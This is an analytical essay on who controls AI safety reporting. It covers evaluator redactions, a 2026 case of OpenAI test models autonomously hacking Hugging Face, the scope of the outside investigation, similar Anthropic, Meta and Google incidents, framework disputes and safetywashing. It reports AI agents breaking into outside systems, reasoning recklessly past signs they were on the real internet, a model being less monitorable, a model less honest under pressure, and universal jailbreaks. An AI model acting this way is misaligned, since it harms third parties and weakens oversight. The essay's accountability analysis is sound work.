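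Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them in return for getting the report at all, and supported a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. His view of the bargain seems fair. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is plausible, since a rival could use a detailed account of what speeds up Anthropic's research. But the redactions also removed METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration down, which regulators would want as much as rivals would. METR at least had the right to say that Anthropic had used its power to redact, and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In the Frontier Risk Report, readers had to trust METR to mention the redactions that mattered.

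### Government, nonprofit and commercial evaluators

Government evaluators face a different mix of the five powers. Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, so no AI company can threaten its budget, but public money doesn't guarantee early access. The institute got Gemini 2.5 Pro late, and it was as rushed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the nonprofit Apollo Research was. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would have the same weakness wherever it depends on a company's consent. A government institute may also have its own reasons, such as national security, to keep a finding quiet.

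Anthropic's October announcement also named SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A fee of $5 million would be half the income of an evaluator that takes in $10 million a year, but a negligible share of Accenture's. Accenture's size protects the firm from financial dependence better than it protects the team doing the work, whose prospects may depend on keeping the client.

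Anthropic's arrangement with METR is harder to reconcile with the operational part of Anthropic's standard. METR's team works in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment and with access it grants. Any evaluator that examines a company's internal systems in depth has to depend on the company in this way to some extent. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said in comments that EconoTimes cites from TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If a second evaluator can repeat a test, readers don't have to rely so heavily on the first evaluator's relationship with the company.

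## Who controls the account of a safety incident

A company can't schedule an accident months ahead, as it can a launch report. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face's. OpenAI held most of the evidence about what its models had done and why, and it decided how much of it outsiders saw. But Hugging Face had its own logs and published before OpenAI did.

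### The first two weeks

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, days after detecting the intrusion. The company attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system but said it didn't know which model was responsible. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer the day after the disclosure to ask whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data.

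*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) gives OpenAI's own dates for the incident. A security alert on 19 July led its staff to the models' activity, they connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company told the public on 21 July. One day is a very short delay, but OpenAI had little to gain from silence by then, because Hugging Face, its forensic specialists and the authorities already knew about the attack and might have traced it to OpenAI.

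The earlier warning signs took longer to become public. An OpenAI team had noticed related misbehaviour in late May, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled a security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant it was. In their Black Hat talk on 5 August, OpenAI staff described the activity from May onwards.

OpenAI (2026) headlined its 21 July disclosure "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The headline did not mention that one partner's models had attacked the other, though OpenAI said so clearly in the text below. OpenAI also wrote, accurately, that its security team had discovered the activity "internally", but left out that the discovery came three days after Hugging Face's announcement. Further down, the company invited other defenders to apply for access to its models.

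In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins called the post "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". The friendly headline had some basis, since Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had supplied a quote thanking OpenAI for its collaboration. Four days later, Delangue asked OpenAI for "radical transparency", the release of the details, and $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

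OpenAI was slow to give those details. Fortune (2026) reported that its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July, and that the company promised a technical report the next day without giving a date. When Hugging Face released a 23-page report at the end of the month, Fortune (2026) compared it with OpenAI's update of seven bullet points. In the first, OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, had taken part. The statement about upcoming models was useful reassurance for a company with a launch ahead of it.

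### The terms of the outside investigation

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail. The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

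OpenAI set the period that the investigators could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such incidents. OpenAI requested the seventh, which was whether the benchmark had contributed to the models' misbehaviour. That question is reasonable, but a "yes" would also shift some of the blame from OpenAI's models to the benchmark.

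Under the agreement, the investigation did not cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes were adequate. The investigators therefore couldn't determine whether OpenAI should have caught the behaviour earlier, which is probably the most embarrassing question for the company.

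The review also covered only part of the incident. OpenAI's own timeline of the models' misbehaviour runs for 69 days, from 12 May to 19 July. In the header, Wijk and colleagues gave their scope as 26 June to 13 July, which is 18 of those days, but in the text they wrote that they had focused mostly on the seven days from 7 to 13 July. Virtually all the records they reviewed came from 7 July or later.

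Those seven days include the whole attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI had a sensible reason to choose them. But they leave out the weeks when OpenAI missed the warning signs, and the six days after the attack when its models were breaking further into the company's own systems.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited the public report to 30 quoted snippets of the models' reasoning, while the investigators' private report had more than 100. The investigators stated at the top of the public report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

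OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators responded with corrections and edits to "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". By contrast, METR said in June that OpenAI's review had not changed the tone of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The edits to the investigators' report may have made it clearer, gentler or both, but outsiders would need to compare the drafts with the final version to find out.

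The investigators added that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting and redaction. They stood by their substantive claims, as METR did after a similar admission in the Frontier Risk Report.

OpenAI also had the advantage when it wrote its own report, because it had seen the investigators' drafts and drew on their work. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. Both reports came out on 26 August and were broadly consistent, so a reader could easily assume, wrongly, that the independent one had verified the company's.

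### How the investigators got more data

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which record what individual AI agents did and how they reasoned. It had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion. On 3 August Wijk and colleagues proposed a broader set, but offered to continue without it as long as they could describe what was missing. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying that the broader set would take much longer to assemble.

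In the next draft, the researchers warned that they might have missed important events because they had transcripts of only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated their analysis on a larger sample and put the share at roughly 30%. It then invited them back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. The final set covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on their main communication channel.

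OpenAI may have needed those extra days to collect the transcripts. But a company also has a reason to avoid an independent report in which the investigators say they saw less than a third of the evidence. If that reason influenced OpenAI, the investigators gained more from their right to describe the gaps than from their original request. An evaluator that can't refuse redactions might still be able to apply this kind of pressure.

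Having more transcripts created another problem, because many were millions of tokens long. The investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They found that it was often unreliable, and they couldn't check everything it produced. Six days on site was very little time for this work, even with the high usage limits that OpenAI gave them.

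### A good precedent or a managed audit

The investigators thought the exercise set "an excellent precedent". OpenAI had let outsiders into an ongoing investigation, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and allowed long conversations with nine of its researchers. It could have published only its own report, which was 37 pages long, compared with 91 for the investigators' report. Forlini noted that OpenAI's report didn't include the prompt its researchers had given the models and was less technical than Hugging Face's. On this comparison, the public learned more because OpenAI let outsiders in.

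In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dated 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal compared the investigation with what an independent audit should be. He cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had "dictated the terms of the audit" and allowed data from only a single week (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). It is fair to say that the evidence covered a single week, though the formal scope was longer. "Dictated" describes the choice of dates better than the choice of questions, which the two sides had agreed on.

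Blumenthal's better argument was about what lay outside the scope. Other researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about this by June. Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had refused any data that METR and Redwood requested, and wanted answers by 24 September. (He was also promoting a bill to make independent audits mandatory, so an inadequate voluntary one helped his case.)

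The narrow scope mattered more once OpenAI used the investigation to answer other people's questions. Representative Greg Casar's 10 August letter to the company also covered two incidents that the investigators didn't examine, one disclosed by the UK AI Security Institute and one found by the testing company Irregular, according to the Office of Representative Casar. In a follow-up letter, the office wrote that OpenAI had responded by pointing to its own publications and to the METR and Redwood report.

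After incidents of its own, Anthropic soon offered METR broader terms than OpenAI had. Their agreement, signed in September for an initial eight weeks, let METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and let employees share confidential information with it. A developer could therefore offer more than OpenAI did, though Anthropic had the advantage of seeing how people reacted to OpenAI's terms. Anthropic also published its own detailed assessment before METR had finished its work, whereas OpenAI's account and the outside one appeared together.

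OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, eight days after the two reports came out and six days before Blumenthal's letter. The company may have wanted the bad news published before it had a product to sell, but the drafting history also supports a less calculated explanation. The investigators had planned to finish on site by 31 July, the work grew as OpenAI supplied more data, and OpenAI sent its last redactions on 24 August. If the company had only wanted to protect the launch, it could have let the reports come out afterwards. Still, eight days gave outsiders little time to read 128 pages and raise objections.

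According to Blumenthal's letter, OpenAI disclosed at launch that Astra was "less monitorable" than earlier models. Investigators relied heavily on the models' written reasoning in this incident, so the change could affect who controls the account of a future one.

### The dismissal of three researchers

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's Hugging Face investigation and that Korbak had been METR's technical contact.

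Korbak said that OpenAI gave the reason only orally, and that it was "the way I communicated with METR". Nobody explained which communication was at fault. Korbak wrote, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni said he was told that OpenAI had lost trust in him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any intellectual property. OpenAI's stated reason in Wang's case was that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked.

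OpenAI defended the dismissals on 9 October, saying that they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the firings to communication with METR.

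OpenAI's statement to NPR is more compatible with Korbak's account. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the company as saying that each of the three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests that contact with the group was part of the complaint. If so, both sides may agree that METR came up but disagree about whether Korbak and Balesni broke a real rule or OpenAI used one as a pretext. OpenAI could largely settle this by telling the three which information it meant, as Balesni invited it to do. METR declined to comment.

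The dismissals came about five weeks after the investigators published their report, so they can't have influenced it, but they could influence the next one. An employee who doesn't know what got Korbak fired has a good reason to tell METR less, even if OpenAI was punishing a genuine leak. The three also worried that OpenAI would use their case to end or narrow METR's access. OpenAI said it was still committed to outside evaluators, whose access Altman had promised on 12 September to expand.

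### Why other companies' incidents came out

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, the earliest in April. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows AI incidents, noted the Google case.

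Incidents from several different months became public within about ten weeks. This may fit the clustering theory, or the companies may have searched their logs after OpenAI's disclosure. The answer depends on when each company found out about its incidents.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin searching 141,006 test runs on 23 July, and that Anthropic identified all three incidents by the next day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported the same reason for the search. If the dates are right, Anthropic wasn't holding these incidents back. The dates rest on Anthropic's word for now, but METR could check them under its new agreement by looking at who had opened the transcripts earlier.

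The timing of the fourth incident's disclosure is also better explained by when Anthropic found it than by a decision to wait. Anthropic's first scan missed the incident, and staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. A sceptic could reply that Anthropic disclosed it because METR was about to see it. In that case, the outside investigation would have prompted the disclosure, rather than a rival's bad news. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

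A leak may have forced Meta to confirm the hack when it did. According to Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, The Information reported the hack, citing people familiar with the matter. Google's timing is harder to explain. On 30 July, Anthropic publicly encouraged other developers to search their records, and it had needed about a day to find its own three cases, yet Google's confirmation came more than a month later. Google may have searched slowly, spent time contacting the victims or preferred to stay silent. The delay fits poorly with the clustering theory, which predicts that bad news triggers an immediate release.

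The companies also shared a supplier, Irregular, which had a role in the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google and in a separate one involving OpenAI's models. Similar mistakes in setting up Irregular's tests could have caused similar accidents, and once Anthropic and Irregular began investigating together, other clients had an obvious place to look. The evidence favours a log search in Anthropic's case but is inconclusive for Meta and Google.

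### First explanations and later corrections

In its July post, Anthropic listed four differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, all favourable to Anthropic. One was that its incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning the main fault was in the test setup. Another was that its newest model had stopped when it identified its target as real.

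In September Anthropic withdrew the first claim and weakened the second. It now thought its models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, disregarding evidence that they were on the real internet. The newest model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the scenario. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed, and that its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly.

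A Meta spokesperson also blamed the setup, attributing the incident to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026). In *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, reporter Huo Jingnan (2026) called Meta's statements "very brief and vague". Fortune (2026) reported that Meta promised "a full retrospective" after its investigation. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) rejected misconfiguration as an excuse and called for federal disclosure obligations.

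The configuration errors that both companies gave as their explanation were real. But a setup error is easier to fix than a model's tendency to attack real targets, and it worries customers less. Companies that disclose quickly will often have to publish before they understand the cause. They could reduce the risk of giving a self-serving explanation by reporting the dates, victims and damage first, and waiting to explain the cause until somebody has tested the explanation.

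## Reassurance and alarm as ways to sell a model

When Anthropic and Meta first blamed their incidents on faulty test setups, they chose the explanation that made their models look safest. Many critics say companies do this routinely, understating a model's danger so that they can launch it. Other critics say companies overstate the danger because a frightening model sounds powerful.

Both charges can be true of the same company, because it makes different claims to different audiences. It may want a regulator to believe that its model stays below the level that requires expensive safeguards, and a bank to believe that the model finds software flaws better than anything else on sale. But anyone who accepts both charges without adding detail can explain any safety report, by treating a mild one as concealment and a frightening one as advertising. Each charge is worth testing only if some finding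 would count against it.

If companies understate danger, they should tend to rate borderline models as safe, especially where a higher risk rating would cost them money. Evidence against this would be a company regularly choosing the higher rating in doubtful cases, even when that was expensive. If companies overstate danger, independent testers should find less danger than the companies announced, and the strongest warnings should be about dangers that are also selling points. Evidence against this would be outsiders confirming the warnings, or a company giving up a lot of sales to act on them.

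### The pressure to declare a model safe

Safety frameworks create much of the pressure to understate danger, because they penalise companies for bad ratings. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, said the original version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing certain thresholds would have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors kept building. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* while presenting the findings of the Midas Project, a group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises.

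Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, so his statement is good evidence that the pressure existed but weak evidence that it affected those calls. However, METR later found Anthropic's evidence for one such call inadequate. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its core promise to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. That weakened the framework, but it may also have led Anthropic to rate its models more honestly, since admitting that a model is dangerous now has milder consequences for the company.

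### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) rates it "High" for cybersecurity, a rating OpenAI had not given any model before. It was also the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three kinds of hacking test the company used. It succeeded in 80% of the simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. However, the outside tester Irregular found that it solved none of the challenges in a separate set of multi-stage attack scenarios. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model deserved a High rating, but gave it one because the company couldn't rule out that the model deserved it.

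This borderline decision went at least partly against OpenAI's own interest. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, reported that the company delayed full access for developers who wanted to build the model into their own software. But the delay may have done the company little harm, because four days after the launch its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the model was rolling out in three popular programming tools.

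The dispute was about what else a High rating required. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its published safety rules, has a table listing risks in one column and safeguards in another. For High cyber ability, the safeguards column requires protection against theft and against misuse by customers. It also requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", meaning heavy use by OpenAI's own staff. The reason given in the risk column is that a model able to get past OpenAI's monitoring could hide other dangers. But that column describes the risk as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction.

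The Midas Project read the safeguards column as having no condition about autonomy and accused OpenAI of launching without the required safeguards. OpenAI read the condition in the risk column as applying to the safeguards too. In the system card, it called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

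The best evidence on the wording is an outside summary of the framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written before anyone had a stake in the matter. It listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cyber rating, but added the word "probably". The Midas Project's reading was therefore the more natural one, though there was already some doubt about it before OpenAI disputed it. A second passage in the framework, on long-range autonomy, makes the question harder to settle. It requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is rated High in any main category. Taken literally, that would also have applied to earlier models that OpenAI had rated High for biology. Either OpenAI had been breaking this rule for months, or the passage implicitly covers only models with long-range autonomy, which would support OpenAI's case.

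OpenAI's reading leaves open whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that, based on substitute tests and internal experts' judgement, the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities". OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for this. It also wrote there that the model's performance in the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and that US government testers saw the model produce new results after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI also advertised the model for "long-running tasks".

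OpenAI handled uncertainty about the model's hacking ability and its autonomy differently. It assumed the model had dangerous hacking ability unless it could rule that out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy until somebody demonstrated it. Under these rules, a 30% chance of each would lead to a High rating for hacking and no extra safeguards for autonomy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, arguing that OpenAI should treat the model as highly autonomous until it can show otherwise.

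OpenAI was more cautious about the risk it had prepared for. It had spent months building safeguards against misuse by customers, but its monitoring of internal use only reviewed activity afterwards, which OpenAI acknowledged wouldn't be adequate for a formal report on internal risks. We'd expect this pattern if commercial pressure influenced the decision, but also if OpenAI's staff sincerely thought the model couldn't work alone for long enough to be dangerous. Internal documents could help distinguish these explanations. If staff were already using the narrower reading in 2025, the note was an honest clarification, but if nobody mentioned it until the model had passed the hacking tests, it looks more like an excuse.

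OpenAI itself published the material its critics used. It also disclosed that testers had found six universal jailbreaks, prompting tricks that consistently got past its automated filter, though it judged that these were no reason to hold back the launch. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had broken California's SB 53, which makes companies follow their own safety frameworks, but noted that the law then punishes the company for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The state's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation.

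The same safeguards were questioned again after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. Nolan (2026) reported in a later Fortune article that the models had operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, asked, "where are the safeguards now". These were newer models, so the attack doesn't establish that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous in February, but it suggests the narrower reading postponed the requirement by only about five months.

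Johnston and others thought the July models had also reached "Critical", the level above High, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about this. Two weeks later, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in an upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI applied the cautious rule even though a Critical rating could hurt it far more than a High one, which is evidence against a general habit of understating danger. But politicians and journalists were watching closely at the time, so OpenAI might act differently under less scrutiny.

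### A big improvement for customers and a small one for safety

On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode that makes its Gemini model reason for longer. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. According to Gallagher, when the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run further safety evaluations and that these supported the launch.

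Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, and the Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. Even if Google's account is right, it told customers about a big improvement while telling people who asked about safety that the model was essentially the old one. Both statements can be true, since longer reasoning can raise scores without any change to the underlying model, but the gain in ability is itself a reason to test for danger again.

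### Safety scores that rise with ability

A company can also reassure people by pointing to better scores on safety benchmarks. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues examined whether such scores measure anything distinct from general ability. They used the word "safetywashing" in a new sense, to mean presenting an improvement in ability as an improvement in safety.

The researchers collected dozens of language models' scores on standard ability tests and combined each model's scores into one number. This number was the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. They then used Spearman's rank correlation to check whether models with a higher number also scored higher on each safety benchmark. The correlation is 1 if both measures put the models in the same order, 0 if there is no consistent relationship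 and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

Suppose five models rank A, B, C, D, E on ability and B, A, C, D, E on a safety benchmark. Two models are each one place out, so the squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is

1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.9

If scores on a safety benchmark rise with general ability, a company could report a safety improvement nearly every time it built a more capable model, even if it did no safety work. Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks, including a popular test of truthfulness, correlated highly with ability, though most tests of social bias did not. More capable models did worse on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, because greater knowledge lowers the safety score.

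A safety score that correlates highly with capability can still be informative, because a more capable model may make fewer harmful mistakes. But a company shouldn't present such a score as evidence of extra safety work. Anthropic put Claude Opus 5.5's record result on its main alignment test near the top of its launch announcement. Readers would have needed to know how closely scores on that test correlate with capability before they could judge what the record meant.

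In 2025 some of the same researchers released MASK, a benchmark that tries to separate honesty from knowledge. It first asks a model a question neutrally to find out what it believes, and then pressures the model to say something else. A model that is wrong but sincere doesn't count as lying. MASK is the test behind xAI's 50% limit on lying. (Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI, worked on both papers.)

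Even with the better test, xAI could still choose when the result mattered. When its coding model far exceeded the limit, xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model made for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just inside the limit. One score that close could easily be a coincidence, but if many of a company's models scored just inside its limits, that would suggest the company was training or testing them until they passed.

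Safetywashing in this original sense matters less for the most serious dangers, because companies now mostly report tests where a higher score means more danger. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was over which safeguards the model's hacking scores required, and nobody claimed that OpenAI had presented those scores as a measure of safety.

### The case that warnings are marketing

The argument that companies exaggerate danger to sell their products has three premises: danger signals ability, ability attracts customers, and companies publish warnings to attract those customers.

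Some dangers make a model more attractive to customers. A model that can break into a bank's computers can also help the bank find its own weak points, and it is probably good at ordinary programming too. OpenAI's warning about Astra described advances in "agentic coding and cybersecurity", a phrase that covers both the product's selling point and its danger. But lying to users or cheating on tests does not make a model more attractive. If warnings are marketing, we would expect companies to promote what their models can do and play down how they tend to misbehave. Anthropic did disclose that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its recent models, but it did so in a system card, whereas it built the whole launch of Mythos Preview around hacking.

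The second premise has good evidence in the case of hacking. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that major companies and governments clamoured for access to Mythos Preview and its OpenAI rival. Many wanted to find out what attackers would soon be able to do, so the warning created demand for the product it was about. Investors may respond similarly. *Against credulous AI hype* argues that Anthropic may have been building excitement before listing its shares.

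The third premise is much harder to establish because it is about motive. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, sees a routine of "scare, hype, release", which he traces to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI first released only a small version, citing the risk of misuse, and released the full model that November. Some of the people behind that announcement later moved to Anthropic, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

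The GPT-2 case fits Marcus's sequence, but it is an odd example of selling because OpenAI gave the model away and had no comparable commercial product at the time. Any benefit would have come from attention, recruits or investors. OpenAI had also said it would release the model in stages and watch for misuse, and by November it had seen no strong evidence of any, so releasing the full model doesn't show that its earlier concern was insincere.

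*AI CEOs are not saying it's dangerous just to hype their product* makes two arguments against the third premise. The first is that if warnings sold AI models, every company would use them, but Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, spent years mocking people who worried about AI. The second is that companies would warn most while raising money, but in 2024, when Anthropic was raising a lot, Amodei published an optimistic essay about AI's benefits.

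The argument from Meta is only moderately strong, because companies with different customers may need different marketing. Meta gave its models away and had an obvious interest in people seeing them as harmless. The argument about timing is worth testing, but one essay is a tiny sample, and Anthropic's planned share listing in 2026 is evidence against it. To test it properly, researchers would have to decide what counts as a major warning before looking at the dates, then list every major warning and every funding round and check whether they coincide more often than chance would predict.

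The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a moral version of the charge in *Dear AI Companies*. He argues that if companies believe their products could cause catastrophic harm, they should stop making them, and if they don't believe it, they are frightening millions of people for money. This argument leaves out a third possibility, roughly Anthropic's stated view, that the danger is real but someone else would build the technology less carefully. That view may be wrong or self-serving, but someone who holds it can sincerely warn of the danger and keep building.

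Even a warning that a company publishes to make money can be accurate. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status and raise investment?* that executives' motives don't determine how smart machines would behave. Outsiders can do much more to determine whether a warning is exaggerated than why the company published it.

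### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, so they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar. The company said the model had found thousands of flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Within weeks the White House was considering rules for releasing new models. By 20 May, however, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that security specialists were calmer and that some thought the wider reaction had been overblown.

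The UK AI Security Institute, which has no model to sell, reported its tests of Mythos Preview in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking challenges. It was also the first to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human about 20 hours, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It finished an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. But the simulated network had no active defenders and the test had no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

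In June, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of all the public evidence it could find. The review distinguished between finding a flaw in software and building an exploit, which is a way to use the flaw in an attack. Much of the coverage had treated these two skills as one.

For exploits, Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks into an index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. One of the four benchmarks behind much of the jump was Anthropic's own, but the others included the UK institute's simulated attacks. This is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic was right to announce a leap in its model's ability to build exploits.

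Some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests and hadn't caused a disaster. Epoch found that the apparent similarity came partly from confusing two versions of Mythos Preview. An early snapshot was close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger. Several of the tests were also so easy that they couldn't distinguish between the best models.

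The choice of comparison also affected how alarming a result sounded. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, noted that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on a well-known security benchmark and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, and called the difference solid incremental progress. The same scores mean that the share of tasks the model failed fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. A writer could alarm readers by citing the drop in failures or reassure them by citing the 16.5-point gain.

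The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Epoch counted serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 organisations, which exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and by 262% in May, or about 3.6 times the average. But Anthropic was also giving its partners up to $100 million worth of use of the model, so they were searching much harder. If the partners had tripled their effort, and flaws found rose in proportion, the new model would need to be only about 20% more productive than what they used before to explain the May figure. With no extra effort, it would need to be 3.6 times as productive. Nobody has published the spending figures needed to judge which is closer.

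A few cases favour the sceptics. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Other AI tools had already searched the same code, which made the test hard but also supports the sceptics, because if older models had left little to find, finding flaws was not a new ability. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was more impressed and rated the model on a par with elite security researchers.

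Epoch's evidence suggests that Anthropic announced a leap in both skills when the public evidence clearly supports only one, though it didn't invent the danger. Marcus went further in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, writing that "to a certain degree, I feel that we were played". In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, who had made an alarmed video about the model, put himself at "50/50" on whether people had overstated its abilities. Mowshowitz offered a way to reconcile some of these views in *Claude Mythos #3*, where he thought the model was roughly on trend for its size but had still crossed the threshold where its hacking ability became frightening.

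The lack of a disaster by June is weak evidence about whether the warning was right. Anthropic had restricted the model and its partners were fixing flaws, which could have prevented the predicted harm.

### How much a warning costs

Companies accused of using warnings as marketing can point to the sales they give up by holding back a finished product. Wiblin thought that selling Mythos Preview widely could have pushed Anthropic's annual revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Against credulous AI hype* replies that he didn't explain this figure, and that the model may not have been ready for release.

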